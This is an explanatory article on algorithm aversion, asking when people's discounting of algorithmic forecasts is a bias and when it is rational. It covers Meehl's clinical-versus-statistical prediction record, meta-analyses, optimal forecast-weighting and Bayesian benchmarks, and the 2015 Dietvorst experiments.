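# Algorithm aversion: when distrusting an algorithm is a bias and when it is rational

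## What algorithm aversion is and why it is called an error

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give a forecast or recommendation less weight because it comes from an algorithm, or to give it less weight than its accuracy deserves. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term in 2015 with experiments on how people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, and they called the behavior erroneous in their paper's subtitle. Much of the later work in psychology, economics and law adopted both the term and that judgment. Whether the judgment is correct matters because courts, hospitals and government agencies use formulas, or are considering using them, to predict who will skip bail or who has heart disease. Others lose money, liberty and sometimes their lives when the people who receive these predictions disregard them out of prejudice,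 but pressing people to comply is also harmful when they have good reasons not to.

In this literature, an algorithm is any mechanical procedure that turns data into a forecast or recommendation. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), a survey of the causes of aversion, describes the procedure as taking inputs, computing, and producing an output such as a probability or a suggested decision. The term covers both a scoring sheet that a parole officer adds up by hand and a large language model. Advice is an estimate or recommendation that a person receives and is free to ignore. An override is a person's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Algorithm appreciation, the opposite of aversion, is the tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm.

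### Two yardsticks for aversion

Researchers measure algorithm aversion against two standards and often treat them as the same. Under the first, a person shows aversion if she gives an algorithm's advice less weight than she would give the same advice from an equally good human adviser. Under the second, she shows aversion if she gives the advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, regardless of how she treats advice from people. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) collects published definitions of both kinds.

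The two measures can disagree. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats, receives a formula's forecast of 140, and raises her own figure to 110, as she would have done with a colleague's forecast. She shows no aversion to the formula relative to a human adviser, but if the formula is far more accurate than she is, she has used it too little. Another manager adopts a colleague's forecast outright but moves only halfway toward a formula's. Although he treats the two unequally, if both are mediocre, his mistake is trusting the colleague too much.

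A single paper can define aversion and appreciation by different standards. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field study of college admissions, describes aversion as discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even though it still outperforms the human alternative. It describes appreciation as giving algorithmic advice more weight than equivalent human advice. One person could show both, trusting a formula over a stranger who gives the same number and then no longer using the formula after its first large error.

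### The record behind the charge

The case for calling algorithm aversion an error rests on a long series of comparisons between experts and formulas. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert looks over the facts and forms an overall judgment, while in statistical prediction, an equation combines the facts by fixed rules. An expert may supply the facts in both cases, so the comparison is about how to combine them. People seem to be better at gathering information than at combining it. William Grove's *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits Meehl with showing that the question was real, when critics thought it was made up, and with reviewing the studies then available, which strongly favored the equations.

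Clinicians were skeptical of Meehl's results. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the idea that people distrust algorithms to his remarks on that skepticism, and note that decades passed before anyone tested the distrust empirically. Meanwhile, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case for the formulas in 1989. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 136 studies of human health and behavior. The mechanical method was about 10 percent more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface, reproduced in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted no more than 5 percent of the 136 studies as wins for the clinicians.

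By these counts, around half of the studies, perhaps more, were near ties. Experts almost never beat a formula. Formulas clearly beat experts in perhaps two studies out of five, and the average margin is modest. In a near tie, the formula is still preferable if it costs less than the expert's time, but a person who sides with the expert loses little accuracy. The studies also cover only formulas that researchers had tested, so they give a general reason to expect mechanical prediction to do well but don't guarantee that any particular product will.

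### The argument in five premises

To get from this record to the claim that a particular person errs, one needs several further assumptions. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The algorithm is more accurate on average than the person, or than the human adviser she would otherwise follow, and she has good reason to believe so.
2. That accuracy carries over to the case at hand.
3. The person knows nothing relevant to the case that the algorithm lacks.
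4. The algorithm aims at what the person wants.
5. Following the algorithm costs the person nothing besides its errors.

If all five conditions hold, giving the algorithm's advice little weight is an error, because following it gives the person a better expected result by her own standards, she can know this, and she has no reason against following it.

Each premise can fail separately. Suppose a cardiologist has a formula for the risk of a heart attack. The formula may be better than she is, but if the hospital has never shown her any test results, the second half of premise 1 fails. Its developers may have built it on patients in their sixties, while her patient is thirty (premise 2). She may know a decisive fact that the formula doesn't include, just as someone predicting whether a man will go to the movies tonight may know that he has broken his leg (premise 3). The formula may predict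 death within a year when the patient cares most about staying able to work (premise 4). And if she follows the formula against her own judgment and the patient dies, she may be blamed when she would not have been for following custom (premise 5).

The usual argument that algorithm aversion is an error rests mainly on premise 1. Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish cases in which algorithms generally outperform people, cases in which nobody knows which is better, and cases in which people generally outperform algorithms. Writers have applied the word "aversion" to all three. Sunstein and Gaffe call aversion a serious mistake only where algorithms generally do better, and even there they write that it "appears to be" one, because a person may have a specific good reason to favor a human judge in a particular case. Because of this reservation, the argument also depends on premises 2 and 3.

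### What "rational" can mean

Someone who calls algorithm aversion irrational may mean that the person's belief about the algorithm doesn't fit her evidence, that her choice doesn't serve her own ends given that belief, or that it doesn't serve everyone it affects.

Different standards often give different answers about whether a choice is an error. Sunstein and Gaffe imagine a retiree who picks his own investments although he realizes that a robo-adviser (an automated investment service) would probably earn him more. His belief is accurate, and his choice may serve him too if he values choosing for himself more than the lost return, which is his own loss. A doctor who overrides a diagnostic formula for the same reason may also have an accurate belief and serve her own ends, but her patients bear the consequences, so she does wrong by the standard of everyone's interest. A person may also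 do very well by following a formula on a whim, even though she has no evidence to justify her confidence in it.

A belief can also be false and still fit the evidence. Someone who has only seen a good algorithm do badly by chance may reasonably think it is a bad one.

The five premises roughly match these questions. Whether a belief fits the evidence depends on premises 1 to 3, which concern accuracy and information. Whether the act serves the person also depends on premises 4 and 5, which concern her goals and burdens. Judging the act by everyone's interest means replacing her goals and burdens with those of all the people affected, which can reverse the verdict in either direction. The stakes are highest for this last question. Sunstein and Gaffe take up the phrase "tragedy of algorithm aversion" from Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues for a situation in which people resist algorithms most in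 the gravest decisions. If algorithms also do better than people in those decisions, the resistance does the most harm where outcomes matter most, in bail hearings or in the treatment of the critically ill. Whether algorithms do better needs separate evidence in each field.

### Mistaken beliefs and preferences

Two people may turn down the same algorithm, one because she thinks it worse than a human expert and the other because she dislikes dealing with algorithms. Antoniou's model keeps them apart. In it, an evaluator judges a piece of work by a human or by an algorithm. She starts with a belief about the average ability of each kind of worker, μₕ for humans and μₐ for algorithms. She then sees some imperfect evidence of the work's quality and takes a weighted average of her starting belief and the evidence. Finally she subtracts a personal dislike, cₕ or cₐ, of relying on that kind of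 worker. When the evidence about the two pieces of work is the same, it cancels out of the comparison, and the human's advantage is

aversion = w × (μₕ − μₐ) + (cₐ − cₕ)

where w is the weight on her starting belief, between 0 and 1. The better the evidence, the smaller w becomes. A gap that comes from beliefs therefore shrinks as people get better able to judge the work for themselves, while a gap that comes from dislike stays where it was.

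In March 2025 Antoniou tested this prediction in an online experiment with 349 people in Britain. Each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct and earned 50 pence for every right verdict. Antoniou told some participants that economists had written the answers, told others that chatbots had, and told a control group nothing about the source. Half the participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and half got questions that called for judgment. Participants treated human and chatbot answers alike for both kinds of question. With fewer than 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest aversion. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou had also decided in advance to treat any gap under 1.5 votes as negligible, on a scale of only −5 to +5.

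Neither part of the formula is an error in itself. The belief that humans do better at some task may be true, and even if it is false, it may fit what the person has seen. A dislike can't be true or false, though one can ask what harm it does and to whom.

Some of the causes on Sunstein and Gaffe's list are beliefs, such as that certain experts have knowledge no algorithm could hold or use, that a task like finding a romantic partner does not suit a formula, or that the algorithm ignores something important. Not knowing why algorithms perform well also belongs in this group. Other causes are closer to preferences, such as the desire to decide for oneself, or the moral or emotional sense that a human should make decisions about prison or asylum. Several mix the two. An investment adviser with ten years' experience may believe that she will beat any algorithm, which may be reasonable even if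 wrong, but she may also refuse to see that the algorithm is better because seeing it would hurt. When people react more strongly to an algorithm's error than to a human's, they could be making a faulty inference or simply forgiving the algorithm less, and these look the same from the outside.

The desire for agency, meaning control over one's own decisions, most plainly challenges premise 5. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a finding by Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues that people will pay a premium to make their own choices. People may enjoy choosing, as when they plan a vacation, or want responsibility for the result. They may also want to practice choosing so that they do it better later, which serves accuracy in the long run. The desire for agency can explain why someone prefers her own judgment to an algorithm's, but not why she would hand a decision to a human expert and refuse to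 hand it to an algorithm, since she gives up control either way. For people who find choosing stressful, giving up control is a reason to use the algorithm.

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) measured how people weigh control against results. In their first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would choose a human expert or an algorithm. Each option promised a return of either 3 or 21 percent, and each either left the final decision to the investor or invested automatically. The algorithm's promised return accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in ratings and the expert's for about 20 percent, while control accounted for 2 percent or less. In a second experiment, 210 people had a real pound to invest, and control made no detectable difference. Neither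 experiment showed a significant preference for the human or the algorithm as such.

A third experiment replaced investing with dating, and the expert or algorithm picked a romantic match with 75 or 95 percent accuracy. Control over the final decision became a stronger factor than accuracy, accounting for 13 to 15 percent of the variation against 8 to 10 percent. On a scale where 4 was neutral and higher ratings favored the algorithm, the average rating was 5.55 when only the algorithm left the final say to the user and 2.22 when only the human did. Participants slightly preferred the human matchmaker overall, with an average rating of 3.5.

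So people do not seem to want control for its own sake in every setting, and some who reject an algorithm are objecting to its terms. But a gap between 3 and 21 percent is huge for an investor, and control might have mattered more to people's choices if the gap had been smaller. In the dating experiment, having the final say also lets a person turn down a bad match. Some of what looks like a desire for control there may be a wish to avoid the one match in twenty, or one in four, that the matchmaker gets wrong.

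### How common aversion is

For a long time, experiments on algorithm aversion seemed to contradict each other. Logg and colleagues had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45 percent of the way toward it, compared with 30 percent for those who believed it came from other people. In later experiments by the same team, this greater reliance on algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy.

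The meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), *AI aversion or appreciation?*, is the broadest attempt to reconcile such results. It pools 442 comparisons from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to call for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, but diagnosing skin cancer does not.

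The results behind these averages vary widely. In the favorable group, with eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a range of −0.14 to 0.67 that should contain the results of four out of five new studies, so a new study there could easily find mild aversion. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, outside coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which kinds of task go with aversion than of what any participant believed. The newest article in the pool dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

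Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 comparisons from 76,142 people and found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion approached zero in the most recent years and was weaker in studies closer to real conditions. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to robots and other embodied machines, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms. Neither study gives much support to the idea that people dislike algorithms regardless of the task.

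Both also compare machines with humans, recording which of the two people favored in studies that range from medical advice to restaurant service and machine-written news. The group in Qin and colleagues' data that bears most on whether aversion is an error is the one in which the coders thought AI more capable and the task personal. People in that group favored humans by 0.43 standard deviations, but the figure is based on only 27 comparisons. We also don't know whether those people had any reason to share the coders' opinion of the machine, or whether they wanted something besides accuracy from a doctor or a recruiter.

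## How much weight an algorithm's advice deserves

Judging that someone gives an algorithm too little weight requires knowing how much weight would have been right. A normative benchmark sets this standard in advance by describing what a rational person with the same information would do. For numerical forecasts, a short calculation gives the benchmark and often shows that a person should not simply adopt the algorithm's figure, even when the algorithm is the better forecaster.

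### Averaging two estimates

Return to the shop manager who expects to sell 100 coats when a formula predicts 140. Suppose that neither her forecasts nor the formula's run too high or too low on average, and that her errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 27 coats, against 23 for the formula. She can keep her own figure, adopt the formula's, or settle in between, with weight w on the formula and 1 − w on herself. The square of the spread of her final errors is then

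w²·sa² + (1 − w)²·sh² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sh·sa

where sh is the spread of the human's errors, sa the spread of the algorithm's, and r the correlation between them. If her misses reveal nothing about the formula's, r is 0. If the two always miss in the same direction and in proportion, r is 1. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes the expression smallest:

w = (sh² − r·sh·sa) / (sh² + sa² − 2r·sh·sa)

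With r = 0.5, the numerator is 729 − 310.5 = 418.5 and the denominator is 729 + 529 − 621 = 637, so w is about 0.66. The combined forecast has an error spread of about 21.3 coats, compared with 27 for the manager and 23 for the formula. Although the formula is more accurate than the manager, giving her forecast about a third of the weight makes the result more accurate than the formula alone, because some of her errors cancel some of the formula's.

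The size of the gain depends on how similar the errors are:

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the algorithm | Spread of the combined errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 21.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 22.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 23.0 |

Once r exceeds sa/sh, here 23/27 or about 0.85, the formula gives the human estimate a negative weight, so if the manager's figure is above the algorithm's, the best guess lies slightly below the algorithm's. At r = 0.9 using the negative weight reduces the spread only from 23 to 22.9, and hardly anyone knows the correlation well enough to try it, so she may as well adopt the algorithm's figure. Correlations can get this high when a person works from the same data as the algorithm in much the same way, but less consistently. If the manager knows something the algorithm doesn't, her errors will tend to resemble its errors less, and her opinion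 deserves more weight.

Small departures from the best weight add little error. At r = 0.5, splitting the difference evenly gives a spread of 21.7. Moving only 30 percent of the way to the formula's figure gives 23.1, about the same as adopting that figure outright. Ignoring the formula gives 27. So a person can be right to discount a better algorithm, and even someone who discounts it too much may lose little accuracy. Relying entirely on the worse forecaster is usually a mistake, and it adds more error. Some experiments on algorithm aversion let people choose only between their own forecasts and the algorithm's, so the results are weak evidence of how people would have blended the two.

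### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure blending by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that she moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The manager who raises an estimate from 100 to 110 after seeing a forecast of 140 has a weight of advice of 10/40, or 25 percent. This is the same quantity as w, so we can compare the weight people put on advice with the weight the formula gives.

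In 2000 Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported that people typically give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, and called the pattern egocentric discounting. Their explanation was that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Because people discount human advice too, giving an algorithm's advice little weight isn't by itself evidence of algorithm aversion. In the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, which measured the weight people gave advice, participants on average moved less than halfway toward the advice whether they believed it came from an algorithm or from people.

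If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the correct weight is 50 percent, whatever the correlation (short of 1), so half is a sensible default for advice from someone who is probably about as good as oneself. A lower weight isn't necessarily a bias, because the correct weight depends on how accurate each forecaster is. For the coat forecasts with r = 0.5, it is 66 percent. If the formula were much worse than the manager, with a spread of 40, it would be 15 percent. Someone who always moves 30 percent of the way toward the advice would use the good formula too little and the bad one too much.

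An average weight also doesn't show which cases get more weight. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give examples of a doctor who uses an algorithm on two equally common kinds of patient. Her average loss (the penalty for errors) is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5. In one example, her loss is 1 against the algorithm's 0.35 on one kind of patient, and 0.5 against 0.65 on the other. If she puts 90 percent of the weight on her own judgment where she is worse and 10 percent where she is better, the combined loss is 0.79, which is worse than either alone. Weights of 25 and 75 percent, which have the same average, reduce it to 0.53, still worse than the algorithm alone. When their strengths differ more (1.15 against 0.2 on one kind of patient, 0.35 against 0.8 on the other), the same 25 and 75 percent give 0.45, which is better than either alone.

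In all three scenarios the doctor gives the algorithm an average weight of exactly 50 percent. Donahue and colleagues' model also assumes that the combined loss on any one kind of case falls between the human's and the algorithm's, which rules out any gain from their errors cancelling out. The differences come entirely from how well the doctor matches the weights to the cases.

### Yes-or-no questions

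Nobody can average a yes and a no, so for such questions the benchmark comes from Bayes' rule, which links a person's degree of belief before seeing evidence (her prior) to her degree of belief afterwards (her posterior). Suppose a doctor believes with probability p that a patient has a disease, and an algorithm says that he doesn't. The algorithm is right with probability q for sick and healthy patients alike, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. The odds of disease after the algorithm's answer are

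p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

Suppose the algorithm's accuracy, q, is 80 percent, and it disagrees with a doctor who thinks the patient is ill. If she was 90 percent sure, the odds of illness fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 percent, and she should still think the patient is ill. If she was 60 percent sure, the probability falls to 27 percent and she should change her mind. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should switch if the algorithm's accuracy exceeds her confidence in this particular case, regardless of how accurate she is on average.

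Suppose a doctor is 90 percent sure about half of her patients and 60 percent sure about the rest, and she is right that often. Out of 100 patients she gets 75 right on her own, and the algorithm gets 80, with the same accuracy in both halves. If she follows it only where she is unsure, she gets 85. Someone who compared only the averages would wrongly call it a mistake for her to ignore the algorithm on the patients she is sure about.

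The harm each kind of mistake does can also change the answer. If missing the disease does far more harm than an unnecessary test, the doctor may reasonably order the test at a probability of 27 percent, even though the algorithm's output is "no".

An ideal Bayesian never expects free advice to make her do worse, because she can still do what she would have done without it and changes course only when she expects to gain. A single piece of advice can still mislead her, and the result assumes that she knows how reliable the advice is, which real people often don't. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. An ideal reasoner in their place could have done at least as well as the better one. At least some people were therefore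 misusing the advice, though it takes more analysis to find out how.

### Separating two kinds of loss

Many researchers define appropriate reliance as following an algorithm when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. If people with an AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet error counts from the same experiments often show that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like relying on it too much. The definition also holds people to a standard they can't meet, since they only know how likely the algorithm is to be right when they decide.

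Guo and colleagues propose an alternative for decisions in which a person must adopt either the human's recommendation or the algorithm's. In the example of the doctor with 100 patients, she and the algorithm agree on 65, and both are right on 60 of those. The choice between them matters only for the other 35. In 13 of these she is 90 percent sure, and she is right 9 times and the algorithm 4 times. In the other 22 she is 60 percent sure, and she is right 6 times and the algorithm 16 times.

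The rational baseline is the result of always following the doctor or always following the algorithm, whichever is better overall. Here that is the algorithm, which is right for 80 patients. The rational benchmark is the result of choosing the better recommendation in each case given everything visible at the time, which gives 60 + 9 + 16 = 85. Combining the two can therefore add at most 5 correct decisions. To reach 85, the doctor must follow the algorithm in 22 of the 35 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 63 percent. Guo and colleagues say that a person under-relies on the algorithm if she follows it less often than this, and over-relies if more often.

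Suppose that she actually gives way in only 11 disagreements, and picks them more or less at random. On average she gets about 77 patients right, 8 fewer than the benchmark. To find out why, Guo and colleagues ask how well a rational person would do if she had to give way exactly as often. That person would choose all 11 from the cases in which she is unsure, and she would get 80 right. The 5 patients between 85 and 80 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the algorithm too rarely. The remaining 3 or so are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the value of combining the two, so that they can compare studies with different payoffs.)

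The doctor can't recover the reliance loss just by deferring to the algorithm more often. If she deferred in 22 disagreements, the ideal number, but still chose which ones at random, she would get about 78 cases right, barely more than before. She would do better to defer every time, which gives 80, and better still to learn which cases to contest.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Together, the people and the AI did better than either did alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from ideal performance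 came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. The rational benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even a perfect reasoner would have gained almost nothing by also using her own judgment. In almost every condition, participants did worse than if they had simply followed the AI.

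In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but they were slightly worse at telling when to follow the AI.

The size of these losses is less certain than their definitions. Hardly any two cases in the experiments were identical, and for its main results the reanalysis treated the observed outcomes as the true probabilities. The simulated rational person therefore knew, in effect, which recommendation would turn out right. This sets the benchmark too high and can inflate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is an upper bound, and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, which errs in the other direction.

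### Experiments without a right answer

This kind of benchmark shows that participants made an error only if they could have worked it out themselves. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) that many experiments fail this test. To call an answer biased, they say, an experimenter must give participants everything a perfectly rational agent would need to find the best answer. That includes the possible outcomes, how the advice relates to them, and how answers will be scored.

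In one of their examples, people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is the right choice if it has the better expected score given the forecast, even if the simulated day turns out dry. But if the experimenter doesn't tell participants how much they lose by getting wet and how much by carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, each of them has to guess, and the experimenter ends up comparing answers to different questions.

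Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI assistance (the 2025 version of their paper is titled *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*). Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support such a conclusion. Participants in the other 29 may well have made mistakes, but the experiments can't establish that they did. The studies come from research on human-computer interaction, so the proportion may be different in the psychological experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name.

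Hullman and colleagues accept approximate information, such as a sample of past cases with the algorithm's predictions and the true outcomes, and define the benchmark as what a rational person could infer from that sample. Requiring a complete list of probabilities and payoffs could excuse almost anyone, since hardly any decision outside a laboratory comes with one. Some choices need even less information than a sample of past cases provides. Someone who is paid for accuracy and has watched an algorithm beat her over many rounds can tell which of them to bet on without calculating a posterior probability.

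Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to predict, with an AI's help, whether students would pass a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose training examples that matched this figure. In the test, they reversed eight of the AI's predictions, and its real accuracy was 58 percent. When workers followed these wrong predictions, the researchers called it "anchoring bias". Collins objects that a benchmark for people's decisions has to use the information they had. A worker who believed the 85 percent figure, and whose own mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, should have followed the AI whenever she was less than 85 percent sure of her own answer.

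### Being nearly right or being less wrong

The weighting formula also assumes a particular payoff, because it minimizes the average squared error. A miss of 20 coats therefore counts four times as much as a miss of 10. The best forecast depends on the payoff. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, gives the example of a machine that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with the high ones more common. The best forecast of its next number is 3.2, the mean, if the penalty is the squared error. It is 4, the median, if the penalty is proportional to the error, and 5, the most common number, if only an exact hit counts.

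Many people seem to care most about whether a forecast is very close to correct. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Being off by two instead of exactly right feels like a bigger difference than being off by 12 instead of 10. Someone with these preferences will choose a forecaster who is sometimes perfect and sometimes far off over one who is always moderately wrong, even if the two have the same average error.

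This can look like algorithm aversion. In some of the experiments described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. The more unpredictable the task, the less likely the algorithm was to forecast perfectly, and the more people chose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

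Whether preferring the more variable forecaster is a mistake depends partly on what the forecast is for. The preference makes sense in a contest that pays only for the exact number, but it is expensive for the shop manager, whose costs grow with every unsold coat. Chicago Booth's article makes the same point about inventory.

The more variable forecaster often isn't more likely to come close to the truth. If the manager's and the formula's errors both follow a bell curve centered on zero, the formula's forecast falls within 5 coats of the truth about 17 percent of the time, the manager's about 15 percent, and the weighted average of the two about 19 percent. So even a manager who cared only about near-perfect forecasts should prefer the formula's forecast to her own, and the average to both. She would be right to choose her own only if her errors had a different distribution, with more near-perfect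 forecasts and more terrible ones than a bell curve allows.

Dietvorst's 2025 experiments used money to separate the two. In one, 502 people watched two models make nine forecasts and then chose one to determine their bonus, which shrank as the squared error grew. One model was exactly right six times out of nine and far off on most of the others. The other was never exactly right but avoided the largest errors, and it earned more on average. Eighty-seven percent chose the model that was usually exact. The forecasts and the bonus rule imply a loss of about 6 cents on an expected bonus of $1.07. The experiment doesn't show whether participants thought being exactly right was worth 6 cents or didn't notice the loss because they would have had to square and add up the errors from memory.

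Another experiment gave 501 people a choice between a model's forecast and their own. For half, the model was always off by one. For the rest, it was exactly right half the time and off by two otherwise. The two versions paid the same on average, but 36 percent of people used the model when it was always off by one and 51 percent when it was sometimes exact. A taste for exact answers explains that difference, but not why about half of those offered the sometimes exact model rejected it. In the practice rounds, participants' own forecasts had missed by 1.77 on average and the model's by 1.00, and only 11 of the 501 had beaten the model. They had seen the model's forecasts, their own and the correct answers side by side for 20 rounds, and they knew how the bonus worked. By the standard that Hullman and colleagues propose, most of those who chose their own forecasts were making an error if they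 wanted the money.

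## Losing confidence after an algorithm errs

Premise 1 requires that the person have good reason to believe the algorithm is accurate, and one way to get such a reason is to watch it work. But every forecaster makes mistakes, so anyone who watches an algorithm for long will see it make some. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human.

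### The 2015 experiments

In the first of the five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each of a series of real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted the applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates on a mix of grades, classmates' respect and career success. Dietvorst and colleagues told them that the admissions office also had a statistical model, which used the same facts and was based on data from hundreds of earlier students.

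The researchers then divided the participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the applicant's true percentile after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true percentile. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's beside them. The control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten forecasts in a paid round, where each one within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

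The other studies changed one or two features of this design. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the payment rule. In Studies 3a and 3b, 410 and 1,036 online participants judged American states instead of students, ranking them by number of departing airline passengers. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and the forecasts of a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

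The model forecast more accurately than the participants in every study. Its forecasts of the students' percentiles had a correlation of .53 with the true percentiles, compared with .16 for the participants' forecasts. For the airline rankings, the correlations were .92 and .69. Participants' errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97 percent larger in the airline task. In Study 1, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves.

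In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it. Watching a human forecast did not significantly reduce betting on the human. Of the 741 people who watched both, 610 saw the model have the smaller average error. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance.

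Confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, showed a similar pattern. In Study 1, the control group's average confidence was 3.04 in the model and 2.70 in themselves. Among participants who had seen both forecasters perform, it was 2.63 in the model and 2.66 in themselves. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies, but seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger.

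So the participants started out trusting the model more than themselves. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

People also reacted less to seeing the model perform when its advantage was larger. In the student task, about three quarters of those who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, often by a small margin. In the airline task, about nine in ten saw it do better, usually by a lot. The test statistics in the paper imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both perform and rejecting the model in Study 1, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. The participants and the number of rounds also differed, so the margin may not be the whole reason. Still, seeing a model with half the participants' error should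 have increased support for it, but it reduced support.

### How far confidence should fall

To find out whether losing confidence this way is a mistake, we need to know how much a rational person would lose. Suppose each forecast is either right or wrong. A common way to represent a belief about a forecaster's accuracy is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which treats the belief as if the person had already seen a right forecasts and b wrong ones. Her estimate of the accuracy is a/(a + b), and the sum a + b measures how firm the estimate is. After she sees k right forecasts out of n, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

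(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Her new estimate is a weighted average of her old estimate and the success rate she has just observed. The firmer the old estimate, the less the new observations change it.

Suppose a person begins with a Beta(18, 2) prior for an algorithm's accuracy, an estimate of 90 percent, and a Beta(6, 4) prior for a human forecaster's, an estimate of 60 percent. She then sees each of them get 6 out of 10 right. Her estimate for the algorithm falls to 24/30, or 80 percent, while her estimate for the human is 12/20, still 60 percent. She has lost confidence only in the algorithm, even though the records were identical. This is rational because 6 out of 10 was worse than she expected from the algorithm but matched what she expected from the human.

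This reasoning justifies a steeper fall in her confidence in the algorithm, but with these starting beliefs it doesn't justify switching her bet to the human. Both forecasters were right 60 percent of the time, and an average of 90 and 60 can't drop below 60.

She can rationally switch to the human if her belief about the human is much firmer than her belief about the algorithm. Suppose her belief about the algorithm starts at Beta(1.8, 0.2), which again has a mean of 90 percent but is equivalent to having seen only two cases. Her belief about the human starts at Beta(70, 30), which has a mean of 70 percent and is equivalent to having seen a hundred.

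| Forecaster | Starting belief | Estimate before | Estimate after 6 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Beta(18, 2) | 90% | 80% |
| Human | Beta(6, 4) | 60% | 60% |
| Algorithm | Beta(1.8, 0.2) | 90% | 65% |
| Human | Beta(70, 30) | 70% | 69% |

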